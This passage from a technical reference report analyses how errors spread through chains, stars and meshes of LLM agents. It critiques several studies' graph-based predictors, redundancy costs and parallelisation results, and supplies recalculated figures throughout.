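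In the chain, the last agent gives the final answer, and the faulty agent is equally likely to be in any position. An error in the last position always makes the final answer wrong, while an error in the first must survive four handoffs to do so. In the mesh, the other four agents each read the wrong answer once and decide independently whether to copy it, and then all five vote. If the faulty agent keeps its answer, the majority is wrong when at least two others have copied it. If the faulty agent returns to the right answer, at least three others must have copied the mistake. The table shows the chance of a wrong final answer, as calculated for this reference.

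| Chance of copying | Chain | Mesh, error persists | Mesh, faulty agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 5% | under 1% |
| 30% | 29% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 39% | 69% | 31% |
| 70% | 55% | 92% | 65% |

Whether the faulty agent repeats its error or recovers, the mesh is safer than the chain when agents seldom copy, and the chain is safer when they usually copy. At copying rates in between, whether the agent repeats its error can alone reverse the ranking. At a 30% copying rate, the mesh is worse than the chain if the agent repeats its error and much better if it recovers.

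The model is crude, because an agent that sees several right answers beside the wrong one will probably copy the wrong one less often than an agent in a chain. Repeated rounds can offset this lower rate. An agent with only a 10% chance of adopting the wrong answer in each round has a 65% chance of holding it after ten rounds if it never changes back (also calculated for this reference).

This pattern fits the two studies, since the faulty agent in Shen and colleagues' study persisted, while the planted answers in Chataigner and colleagues' study appeared only once. But the studies don't prove that persistence caused the difference, because they also used different models, speaking orders and measures, and neither varied persistence alone.

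### From one planted error to many fresh ones

Because planted-error experiments leave out how often agents make mistakes, they can mislead when one arrangement has more agents than another.

Suppose each agent errs at a step with a small probability *e*. In a chain with one agent per step, every error enters the shared state. In a star with *k* leaves, the leaves make *ke* errors per step on average, and each error enters the state with probability *s*. The star therefore adds *kes* errors per step on average, which is fewer than the chain's *e* only if *s* is below 1/*k*. This ignores the hub's own mistakes and errors that several leaves share. With four leaves, the threshold is 25%. If 10% of single-leaf errors enter the state, the star adds 0.4 times as many errors as the chain, and if 40% do, it adds 1.6 times as many (calculated for this reference).

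*s* could be measured by planting an error in one leaf. Chataigner and colleagues' results suggest that *s* can be well below 25% when the hub has the full problem and the other leaves are right, though their task was a yes-or-no judgement.

The chain and the full network in Shen and colleagues' study had the same number of agents, and so the same number of possible mistakes. The network that spreads each error further should therefore also lose more accuracy to fresh errors, unless it makes up for this by spreading more right answers. Their GPT-4o results are consistent with this, since the chain was more accurate on average.

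Errors that researchers did not plant can also persist. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the typical delay between an error's entry and its visible effect was 67% of the run's length. Every later agent inherits a wrong number in the shared state, so the number has a similar effect to an agent that repeats its mistake. Whether later agents encounter the error again and can reject it probably matters more than whether researchers planted it.

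### Conflicts that remain

Some results disagree even on similar tasks. On word problems from GSM8K, the fully connected GPT-4o network of Shen and colleagues scored 8.2 points lower than their chain. On a sample of problems from the same test, the fully connected network of Yu, Wang and colleagues finished 2.1 points ahead of their chain, even though it included an agent that argued for wrong answers. The 2.1-point difference may be chance, but the 8.2-point difference needs an explanation. Speaking order may explain it, because Yu, Wang and colleagues let all agents answer independently before any exchange.

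The evidence on chains with a persistently faulty agent is also mixed. Shen and colleagues found that chains spread a wrong answer least with GPT-3.5, but that chains and trees lost substantial accuracy with GPT-4o. The tests differed in the model, the planted instruction and the way the group reached its final answer, so we cannot tell which of these mattered.

Researchers could answer part of the question with the twelve-step task by planting errors in single agents and varying how long the errors persist. In the star, they could alter one leaf's proposal at a single step or at every step. In the mesh, they could alter one agent's first-round answer, then either let the agent revise normally or make it repeat the error. They could then compare fresh, one-off and persistent errors under the same model, rules and scoring.

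## Predicting error growth from the communication graph

If the links between agents determined how errors grow, a developer could choose between a chain, a star and a mesh without running any models. Parks and Alharthi designed their twelve-step experiment to test this idea. They calculated three numbers from each communication graph, used them to rank the arrangements, and compared the rankings with the measured errors.

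### From a diagram to a matrix

The first step is to write the graph as a table with one row and one column for each agent. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 otherwise. Dividing each row by its total gives a matrix *P*, whose entries are the weights each agent gives to what it reads. If a judge reads four leaves, its row has 0.25 in each of their columns.

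Multiplying a list of errors by such a matrix gives the errors after one round of messages. Suppose two agents read each other, and each agent's new error is half of the other's previous error. If both start with an error of 8, both have 4 after one round and 2 after the next. A list of errors that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, as it does here, is called an eigenvector, and the factor, here 0.5, is its eigenvalue.

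After many rounds, the pattern whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value dominates the rest. That absolute value is the spectral radius, written *ρ*(*P*), and is unrelated to the error correlation *ρ*. Every disturbance eventually dies out if the spectral radius is below 1, and almost any disturbance eventually grows if it is above 1.

Parks and Alharthi add up the influence that travels over one link, two links, three links and so on:

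*M* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹ = *I* + *γP* + *γ*²*P*² + *γ*³*P*³ + …

Here *I* is the identity matrix, representing each agent's effect on itself. The discount *γ* weakens influence by a fixed share at every link, and was set to 0.9 without being measured. In the twelve-agent chain, the first agent's influence on the last is therefore 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The matrix *M* is called the successor representation, a term from reinforcement learning, where it describes how often a learner can expect to visit each situation in future.

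### Three measures and their test

The spectral radius of *M* should predict cumulative error. The spectral gap (the distance between the two largest eigenvalues of *M*) should predict how fast agents agree. The condition number (the ratio between the most and the least that *M* can stretch a list of errors) should predict sensitivity to a planted shift.

| Measure of *M* | Chain | Mesh | Star | Rank correlation with the results |
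|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Spectral gap | 0 | 9.23 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 1.0 |

The chain should have been the safest arrangement by spectral radius, but it had the largest cumulative error. The condition number ranked all three arrangements correctly for the planted shift, and Parks and Alharthi recommend calculating it first when choosing an arrangement.

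Three arrangements are too few to support that advice. They can come in only six orders, so a measure with no predictive value would match the results perfectly one time in six by chance. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that such a correlation has almost no statistical power. The order of chain and mesh in the sensitivity test was also close to chance, since their means differed by about 10 with a standard error of about 28. The −1.0 for the spectral radius does not account for the tie between star and mesh. With the usual treatment of ties, it would be −0.87 (both figures calculated for this reference).

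The spectral gap has a different problem, which is that it can be large even when the agents would never agree in DeGroot's averaging model. In that model, the second-largest eigenvalue of *P* in absolute value sets the speed of agreement. For the star that eigenvalue is −1, so the hub and the leaves would swap opinions forever. Converting *P* to *M* turns −1 into 0.53, the smallest eigenvalue of *M*, so the star still gets a large gap.

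### How the graphs were drawn

The chain's graph has twelve agents, one for each step. The star's graph has five agents and the mesh's has four. Both of these graphs cover a single step, and the results go back to the same agents. This difference alone produces the contrast between 1 and 10.

If every agent reads at least one other, each row of *P* sums to 1, so the spectral radius of *P* is 1 and that of *M* is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however the agents are linked. In a graph without loops, influence ends after a limited number of links, so every eigenvalue of *P* is 0 and the spectral radius of *M* is 1. The star and the mesh also have no loops if we draw them over all twelve steps, because no call reads a later one, and the spectral radius of *M* is then 1 for all three arrangements. If we instead draw the chain like the other two, as one agent that reads its own previous result, it is 10 for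 all three (an observation made for this reference).

The condition number also depends on how the graph is drawn, though less drastically. A chain of 21 agents would have a condition number of 13.2, slightly above the mesh's 13.0, which doesn't change with the number of steps. The predicted order of chain and mesh would therefore switch at 21 steps (calculated for this reference).

The condition number also changes little when one leaf controls a star. Parks and Alharthi consider a malicious leaf that persuades the hub to give its proposal extra weight. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and Parks and Alharthi prove that the condition number can't exceed about 98.5, more than three times its normal value. But even when the hub ignores the other three leaves completely, which removes all the star's redundancy, the actual condition number is only about 35, compared with 28.6 for a hub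 that treats all four equally (calculated for this reference).

### Why the chain looked safest

Parks and Alharthi explain the reversal by pointing out that, in the growth law *eₜ* = *L* · *eₜ₋₁* + *ηₜ*, eigenvalues describe only what happens to the error carried over from the previous step. The graph does not represent the fresh error *ηₜ*. An arrangement can therefore be good at damping old errors and still do badly because its agents keep making new ones that the other agents don't outvote.

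This explanation is right, but it overstates the usefulness of the spectral radius, which can't even detect the growth of an existing error in a chain. If every agent enlarges the error it receives by a quarter, as Rule 1 does under Parity A, an error at the first agent is 11.6 times as large at the twelfth. Yet all the eigenvalues of the link matrix are 0, because the error eventually reaches the end of the chain and goes no further. They would be 0 even if each agent multiplied the error by ten (again calculated for this reference). The spectral radius describes long-run behavior, which can be irrelevant to a process that stops after twelve steps.

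### The corrected measure

To repair the prediction, Parks and Alharthi multiply the spectral radius by a factor for merging:

corrected gain = *ρ*(*M*) · √[(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + … + 1/*kₙ*)/*n*]

where *kᵢ* is the number of proposals that agent *i* merges, or 1 if it merges none. They report that this ranks the chain worst and the star and mesh about equal, as in the experiment. The printed formula does not do so.

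| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of *M* | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Factor for merging | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.92 |
| Corrected gain | 1 | 5 | 5 to 9.2 |
| Measured cumulative error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |

We calculated the second and third rows for this reference. The star has a range because the text and the formula differ. By the definition of *kᵢ*, only the judge merges anything, which gives 0.92, but in the text the factor is about 0.5 for the whole star. On either reading, the chain comes out safest by a wide margin.

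The merging factor alone ranks the chain last. But that factor is the √*k* rule for averaging in another form. One can calculate it from the number of proposals per step without a graph, and the spectral radius adds nothing useful to it.

The conflict is clearer in a second version of the formula, which covers agents with correlated errors. If their errors are fully correlated, the star should do exactly as well as the chain, but this version gives a corrected gain of 1 for the chain and 10 for the star.

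### A threshold for contagion

Xie and colleagues use the graph differently, to predict whether a false claim will take hold. They borrow the mathematics of epidemics. In each round, an agent that reads the claim from one neighbour adopts it with probability *β*, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. While few agents hold the claim, one round multiplies its main pattern of spread by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *A* is the table of ones and zeros before anyone divides the rows. The claim should therefore spread when

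*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

The rows of *A* are not normalized, so *ρ*(*A*) depends on the number of links. It is 2 for a star with four leaves and 4 for five agents who all read each other. In a one-way chain it is 0, so the left side of the criterion is 0 for any *β* and the criterion can never predict growth.

The runs with a meaningless codeword, described in the previous section, test the prediction directly. Xie and colleagues fitted *β* and *δ* to the measured curves, and the two columns with *ρ*(*A*) were calculated for this reference.

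| Five agents | *β* | *δ* | *ρ*(*A*) | *βρ*(*A*) − *δ* | Share with the codeword after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| All read all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.46 | 98% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | 92% |

In the chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents, although the criterion predicts that it will fade. The full equations fit the chain's curve well, so the error comes from using the eigenvalue as a shortcut. The eigenvalue gives a growth factor of 0.995 per round, which describes only the slow forgetting after the codeword has reached the last agent. At that rate, half the agents would drop the codeword after about 138 rounds, but the experiment lasted five rounds.

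The fitted *β* falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 when every agent reads every other agent, which also casts doubt on how much the graph explains. Xie and colleagues intend *β* to describe the agents and *A* to describe their arrangement, so similar agents should have a similar *β* in any arrangement. One possible reason for the drop is that an agent with four messages in its prompt attends less to each of them.

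The matrix's spectral radius can also suggest growth where there is none. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly three agents shift each other's preferences for certain styles of reasoning, such as working step by step. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is 1, to represent an agent keeping its own preference, so the spectral radius is always at least 1. The chain's radius was about 1.002, just above the supposed threshold for growth, although only about 1% of the first agent's influence reached the last. Liu acknowledges the problem and advises looking at how far the radius exceeds 1.

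### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain an error

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can combine reliable voting with limited spread of errors.

Requiring each agent to reach a given accuracy sets a minimum number of links. If 32 agents are each independently right 65% of the time, and each takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time.

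A false claim spreads if each agent that holds it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. When every agent has *k* links, that average is *qτk*, where *q* is the chance that an agent adopts a claim it receives, and *τ* is the expected number of times an agent sends the claim over one link before correcting itself. To keep false claims from spreading, *k* must therefore be no more than 1/(*qτ*). Niu and colleagues set *τ* to 0.12 in their example.

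| Chance of adopting the claim | Numbers of links that meet both demands |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | none |

In the last row, errors can spread in every network that is good enough at voting. Niu and colleagues prove that this is also true of irregular networks, because the spectral radius is always at least the smallest number of links any agent has.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agents' answers are independent. If all the agents make more than about 29% of their mistakes together, no number of links will bring the vote to 90% accuracy (calculated for this reference). Every network then fails the first requirement, even without contagion.

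The upper limit also assumes that a new link adds exposure without weakening the old ones. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender that divides a fixed budget among its readers. The average number of new adopters is then the same for every graph, however dense. Dividing the entries in this way always produces a spectral radius of 1, as in the matrix *P* of Parks and Alharthi. A language model's message normally enters every reader's prompt in full, which favours the first assumption. But if readers that receive many messages give each one less weight, the actual effect of a new link is somewhere between those two cases.

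In 21,000 simulated runs, outbreaks became more common gradually, without a sharp jump at the predicted threshold. Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With a one-in-three chance of adoption, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent and in 19.6% with 30 links, although the theory puts these cases on opposite sides of the threshold. With a fixed budget and a two-thirds chance of adoption, the outbreak rate varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links, even though the predicted spread was the same.

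They then planted one false answer among six agents running grok-4.3. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted it directly when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. These figures had to match the theory exactly, because each prompt stated how reliable the agent's own source was and gave the neighbour's report a reliability of 80%, and the model followed the stated numbers in all 420 decisions. The two agents with less reliable sources therefore always adopted the false answer, and the other four never did. Niu and colleagues describe the test as one of following instructions, and it gives little evidence of how often real agents believe each other's mistakes. It also leaves out the benefit of extra links, because no agent took a majority vote.

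### Measuring the agents as well as the links

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) tested how well a simple graph formula predicts influence among ordinary agents. They pushed one agent towards or away from a value such as national security, then measured how far the final answers moved. Their formula combines an agent's general tendency to follow others with the number of final agents the altered agent can reach and the number of agents it receives input from. The formula explained 12% of the variation over 144 combinations of value, arrangement and position. Its predictions had a correlation with the measured results of 0.67 in the mesh and 0.52 in the chain, but −0.23 in the star, where higher predictions tended to accompany lower measured results.

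Yu and colleagues take more account of the agents. Their method, REPA, builds on their paired runs with and without a planted error, in which they score the change in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1. From many such pairs, they estimate how changes in earlier messages combine in each agent's input and how much of the combined change survives in its output. They then multiply these responses along each route through the system. If one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the route passes on 40%. They add up all the routes to predict the change in the final answer.

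The sum resembles *M* but improves on it in two ways. It uses measured responses instead of equal weights and an arbitrary discount of 0.9. It also counts each call as a new agent, even when a workflow has several rounds, so there are no loops and the sum ends with the longest route. The method needs no eigenvalues, so it works for a chain.

On new questions, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final answer. REPA was much better at ranking cases than at predicting the size of a change, where its average error was about 0.23, against 0.25 for the direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, it ranked cases well on both DNA and photosynthesis, but its average error was 0.02 on DNA and 0.39 on photosynthesis.

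REPA may outperform direct regression partly because it uses the place where the error entered, whereas the regression pools cases with different places of entry. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the false input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The graph was the same in both cases, so no measure that uses the graph alone could have predicted the difference. A fairer comparison would fit a separate regression for each place of entry. The language model that scored the changes was also given a description of the planted error and told to ignore it, but the description may still have influenced the scores.

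The main advantage of the graph measures is that they require no runs. REPA does require them, and Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent, but a related calculation can help find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a workflow, the calculation identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In another test with disabled agents, restoring the prompt of the one agent the calculation selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

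REPA would still have a serious gap on the twelve-step task, because it would predict none of the cumulative error that comes from fresh mistakes. If nobody plants an error, the source of the disturbance is zero and so is the predicted change. The equations can represent fresh mistakes with an extra term at each agent for whatever the fitted responses fail to explain. This term travels along the same routes, as *ηₜ* does in the growth law, but someone would have to measure its size. The fitted responses are also linear, so they can't reproduce the jump that occurs when an error pushes the Value across 70.

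## What redundancy costs and how it compares with a single agent

The chain makes one model call per step, the star five and the mesh eight, so twelve steps take 12, 60 and 96 calls. Parks and Alharthi therefore changed the amount of computation along with the arrangement, and their results can't show which of the two reduced the error.

| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls in twelve steps | 12 | 60 | 96 |
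| Calls that must run one after another | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Reduction in cumulative error | 1 | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| Independent attempts per step that would give this reduction by averaging | 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

We calculated the call counts and the last row for this reference. By this rough comparison with a plain average, the star's five calls per step were equivalent to about three independent attempts, and the mesh's eight calls were equivalent to slightly fewer attempts than that. The mesh made 36 more calls than the star, with no measurable improvement.

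Waiting time grows less than the number of calls because the four leaves can work at the same time, as can the four agents in each mesh round. A step therefore takes two calls in sequence instead of one.

### Controls that would separate the two effects

The most informative addition would be a chain in which five agents carry out each step independently and a program passes on the most common result. This would use 60 calls, as the star does. If it matched the star's accuracy, the star's advantage would come from repeated attempts, and the judge would be unnecessary. The same comparison for the mesh would use eight samples per step and would show whether exchanging answers improves accuracy.

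The control experiment would need 6,000 calls for a hundred trials with five samples per step. Parks and Alharthi made at least 16,800 calls for their three arrangements within six hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the control would take little more than two hours (calculated for this reference).

Comparing the chain with a single agent that carries out all twelve steps in one reply would test whether the handoffs matter. The single agent could reread its earlier arithmetic, which the chain's agents can't do. But it would also see its earlier mistakes, and in the long-execution experiments described earlier, visible mistakes made further ones more likely. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same total token limit. The chain's twelve replies can contain 3,000 tokens in total and the star's 60 replies 15,000, which is enough for five complete single-agent runs of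 3,000 tokens each.

The money could also go towards a better model. A chain of twelve calls to a model that costs five times as much per call costs roughly the same as the star. Suppose the cheap model gets 10% of steps wrong, and a program takes a majority vote among five copies. If the copies err independently, the vote is wrong at 0.9% of steps, and the expensive model would need an error rate nearly twelve times lower than the cheap model's to match it. If all five copies share half of their mistakes, the vote is wrong at 5.1% of steps, and the expensive model needs only about half the cheap model's error rate (calculated for this reference).

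### Teams that use tools and divide the work

Kim and colleagues compared teams with a single agent, though on a different kind of task. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams usually had three working agents. The table gives average success rates for the two task sets on which teams did worst and best.

| Arrangement | PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | Finance Agent (financial analysis) |
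|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56.8% | 34.9% |
| Independent | 17.0% | about 55% |
| Centralized | 28.2% | 63.1% |
| Decentralized | 33.2% | 60.9% |
| Hybrid (a central agent plus some direct links) | 34.6% | 60.4% |

Teams performed 39–70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft and up to 81% better on financial analysis. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. In financial analysis, separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and competitors, then combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on.

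PlanCraft resembles the twelve-step task in that respect, but its results don't show that redundancy fails on serial work. Its agents used tools and divided or discussed the job, whereas each leaf in the star repeats the whole step. Even the independent team, whose performance fell by 70%, never voted, and each of its three agents was allowed fewer turns than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues' figures imply that the centralized team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the hybrid team nearly five times as many (calculated for this reference). This contradicts their statement that all arrangements had the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but success per thousand tokens was 67.7 for the single agent and only 21.5 for the team. The settings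 also suggest unequal budgets, because they allowed a single agent at most 10 turns and the three workers of a centralized team 45 between them.

If the teams did use more computation, they lost on PlanCraft despite that advantage. Some of their gain on financial analysis could also have come from the extra computation, as in the twelve-step experiment.

### What an amplification of 17.2 means

The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which Kim and colleagues put at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones, with the single agent set to 1. Independent teams fail on 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent (calculated for this reference). The amplification figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

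An early version of the paper defined amplification as this ratio of failure rates. In the revised version, Kim and colleagues distinguish a task-level figure of between 1.1 and 1.3 from a trace-level figure, which gives the 17.2 and the 4.4. They say the trace-level figure comes from "execution-trace token analysis" but give no formula. Readers therefore can't tell what counts as one error, whether a mistake that three agents repeat counts three times, or whether longer records score worse only because they contain more text.

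The amplification figures also seem to conflict with another result in the paper. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams have checking, yet the amplification figures show them multiplying errors by 4.4, so the two measures probably count different things.

"Numerical drift" is probably the most relevant measure for a shared number. It occurs when rounding or unit conversions accumulate until a result is more than 5% off. Its rate was 20.9–24.1% for single agents, 18.3% for centralized and decentralized teams, 23.2% for independent teams and 26.4% for hybrid teams. So a central check helped, but no more than direct discussion did, and the effect was much smaller than you would expect from the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

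### Speed, conflicts and messages

A team that divides the work may also finish sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, borrow their predictions from research on computers that work together. Amdahl's law, a standard result in that field, says how much faster *s* workers can finish a job if a share *p* of it can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

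Five agents can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if only a fifth can (calculated for this reference). In the twelve-step task, no step can start before the previous one ends, so assigning steps to different agents gives no speedup.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also predict a tradeoff between centralized teams, whose tasks are assigned in advance, and decentralized teams, whose agents choose their own tasks. Agents in a centralized team need few messages and rarely interfere with each other, but one slow agent can hold up the rest. In a decentralized team, others can take over from a slow agent, but the agents have to negotiate and may overwrite each other's files. The centralized team has no hub agent that merges answers, so it isn't a star as this report uses the term.

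One study tested teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 on jobs of twenty programming tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were independent in the most parallel version, and sixteen depended on each other in the most serial one.

| Median over all runs | Assigned in advance | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
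| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The predictions mostly held. Parallel jobs gained the most from extra agents, and serial jobs gained almost nothing. A typical team that chose its own tasks took longer than a single agent. On serial jobs with fixed assignments, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13 times.

The conflicts came from several agents writing to a shared state. Two agents edited one file at once, an agent replaced a teammate's finished file, or an agent began a task before the code it depended on existed. The star and the mesh in the twelve-step experiment avoid these conflicts because only one result per step enters the state. Their extra work therefore consists of repeating steps and comparing results, whereas much of the extra work in these programming teams was coordination.

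In the Stanford HAI article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Yang estimates that each additional layer of agents passes on only about 54% of the findings it should, because agents leave some out of their summaries and sometimes misunderstand their instructions. In this model, a single agent always delivers the most findings from a given pool. At equal cost, delegation can still deliver more, because a single agent's bill grows faster than the number of findings it keeps in its context, but two layers overtake one only above about 400 findings.

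### Splitting a long series of updates

Some tasks that look serial can run in parallel. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and agents must say where each cup ends up after twelve swaps. An agent given only swaps 4 to 6 can work out their combined effect without knowing where the cups are beforehand. For example, it might find that whatever is in position 1 ends up in position 3. Four agents can each do this for three swaps at the same time. Two rounds of pairwise merging then give the effect of all twelve swaps, so the longest sequence is about five stages instead of twelve.

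Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, work out the general case. With *N* updates and *w* agents, the longest sequence shrinks from about *N* stages to about

*N*/*w* + log *w*

at a cost of about *w* messages. For 1,024 updates, 32 agents would need about 37 stages and 1,024 agents about 11 (calculated for this reference, ignoring constant factors). The total work stays at about *N*, however many agents share it. For updates that can be undone, such as swaps, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the sequence can't be shorter than about *N*/*w* and that the number of messages must grow with the number of agents.

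Two conditions make this possible. The updates must be associative, meaning agents can combine neighbouring updates in any grouping without changing the result. The combined update must also come from a fixed, finite set, so an agent can write it down briefly. For five cups, a list of five positions is enough.

The twelve-step task meets the first condition, since applying rules in sequence is always associative, but it fails the second in practice. If the Value starts in the normal range of 34.50 to 115.50, it can take 8,101 values to two decimal places, which with nine Levels makes 72,909 possible states (calculated for this reference). Because neighbouring Values on either side of a threshold are treated differently, an agent that doesn't know the starting state would have to write down what its steps do to each possible state. That would take far longer than waiting for the previous agent's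 result.

In other tasks, extra agents save no time because the questions must be answered in order. For example, to find the friend of someone's boss, the agents must first identify the boss. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe a method that follows a chain of *k* such facts in about *k* stages. Adding agents does not make it faster, and the number of messages still grows with *k*.

Even a successful split only makes the work faster. Together, the agents must get about as many updates right as a single agent would, and one wrong block makes the final result wrong. To also make the result more reliable, several agents would have to work out each block, which again multiplies the number of calls.

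### When a single agent rarely errs

Better models make redundancy less useful on short tasks, but they make longer tasks feasible, where redundancy can be useful again. The table compares using one agent per step with taking a majority vote of three, assuming that one wrong step makes the whole run fail. The last column assumes that all three agents share a fifth of each agent's mistakes. All figures were calculated for this reference.

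| Errors per agent and step | Steps | One agent | Three, independent errors | Three, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 28% | 71% | 62% |
| 1% | 12 | 89% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | under 0.01% | 74% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | over 99.9% | 98% |

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, voting raises the chance of an error-free run by about one percentage point over twelve steps but by 45 to 63 points over a thousand. Shared mistakes limit this gain in long runs. Better reasoning may also make them a larger fraction of the remaining mistakes, since it removes careless slips more easily than a false belief common to every copy.

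Whether voting is worth the extra calls also depends on whether anything can check the final result. With a reliable check, a developer can rerun the whole task with a single agent per step until the result passes. At a 10% error rate over twelve steps, this takes about 43 calls per correct result, compared with 51 for voting at every step. At a 1% error rate over a thousand steps, rerunning would take about 23 million calls and voting about 4,000. These figures were calculated for this reference and assume independent errors. MAKER's adaptive vote needs even fewer calls on very long tasks, because the votes needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

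The study of tool-using teams seems to suggest a simpler rule. In its journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent passes a threshold, which the earlier version puts at a success rate of about 45%. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task set. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

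The threshold would be a bad rule for voting. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among three independent agents improves accuracy only if each agent is right more than half the time, and the gain is largest, at almost 10 percentage points, when each is right 79% of the time (calculated for this reference). The threshold therefore seems to reflect the overhead of dividing and coordinating work, which a strong single agent can avoid.

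Results for newer models don't show that teams have lost their advantage. Kim and colleagues ran tests on web research tasks with three models they had not used to fit their predictions.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

With 100 tasks, GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily be due to chance, and choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results inflates all three gains. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best for every model, but it was best for none. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The results are for whole tasks, so they don't measure the error rate of a single update.

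Even a measured average error rate could be misleading, because a model can be nearly perfect at most steps and still fail at a few, as in Checkers Jumping.
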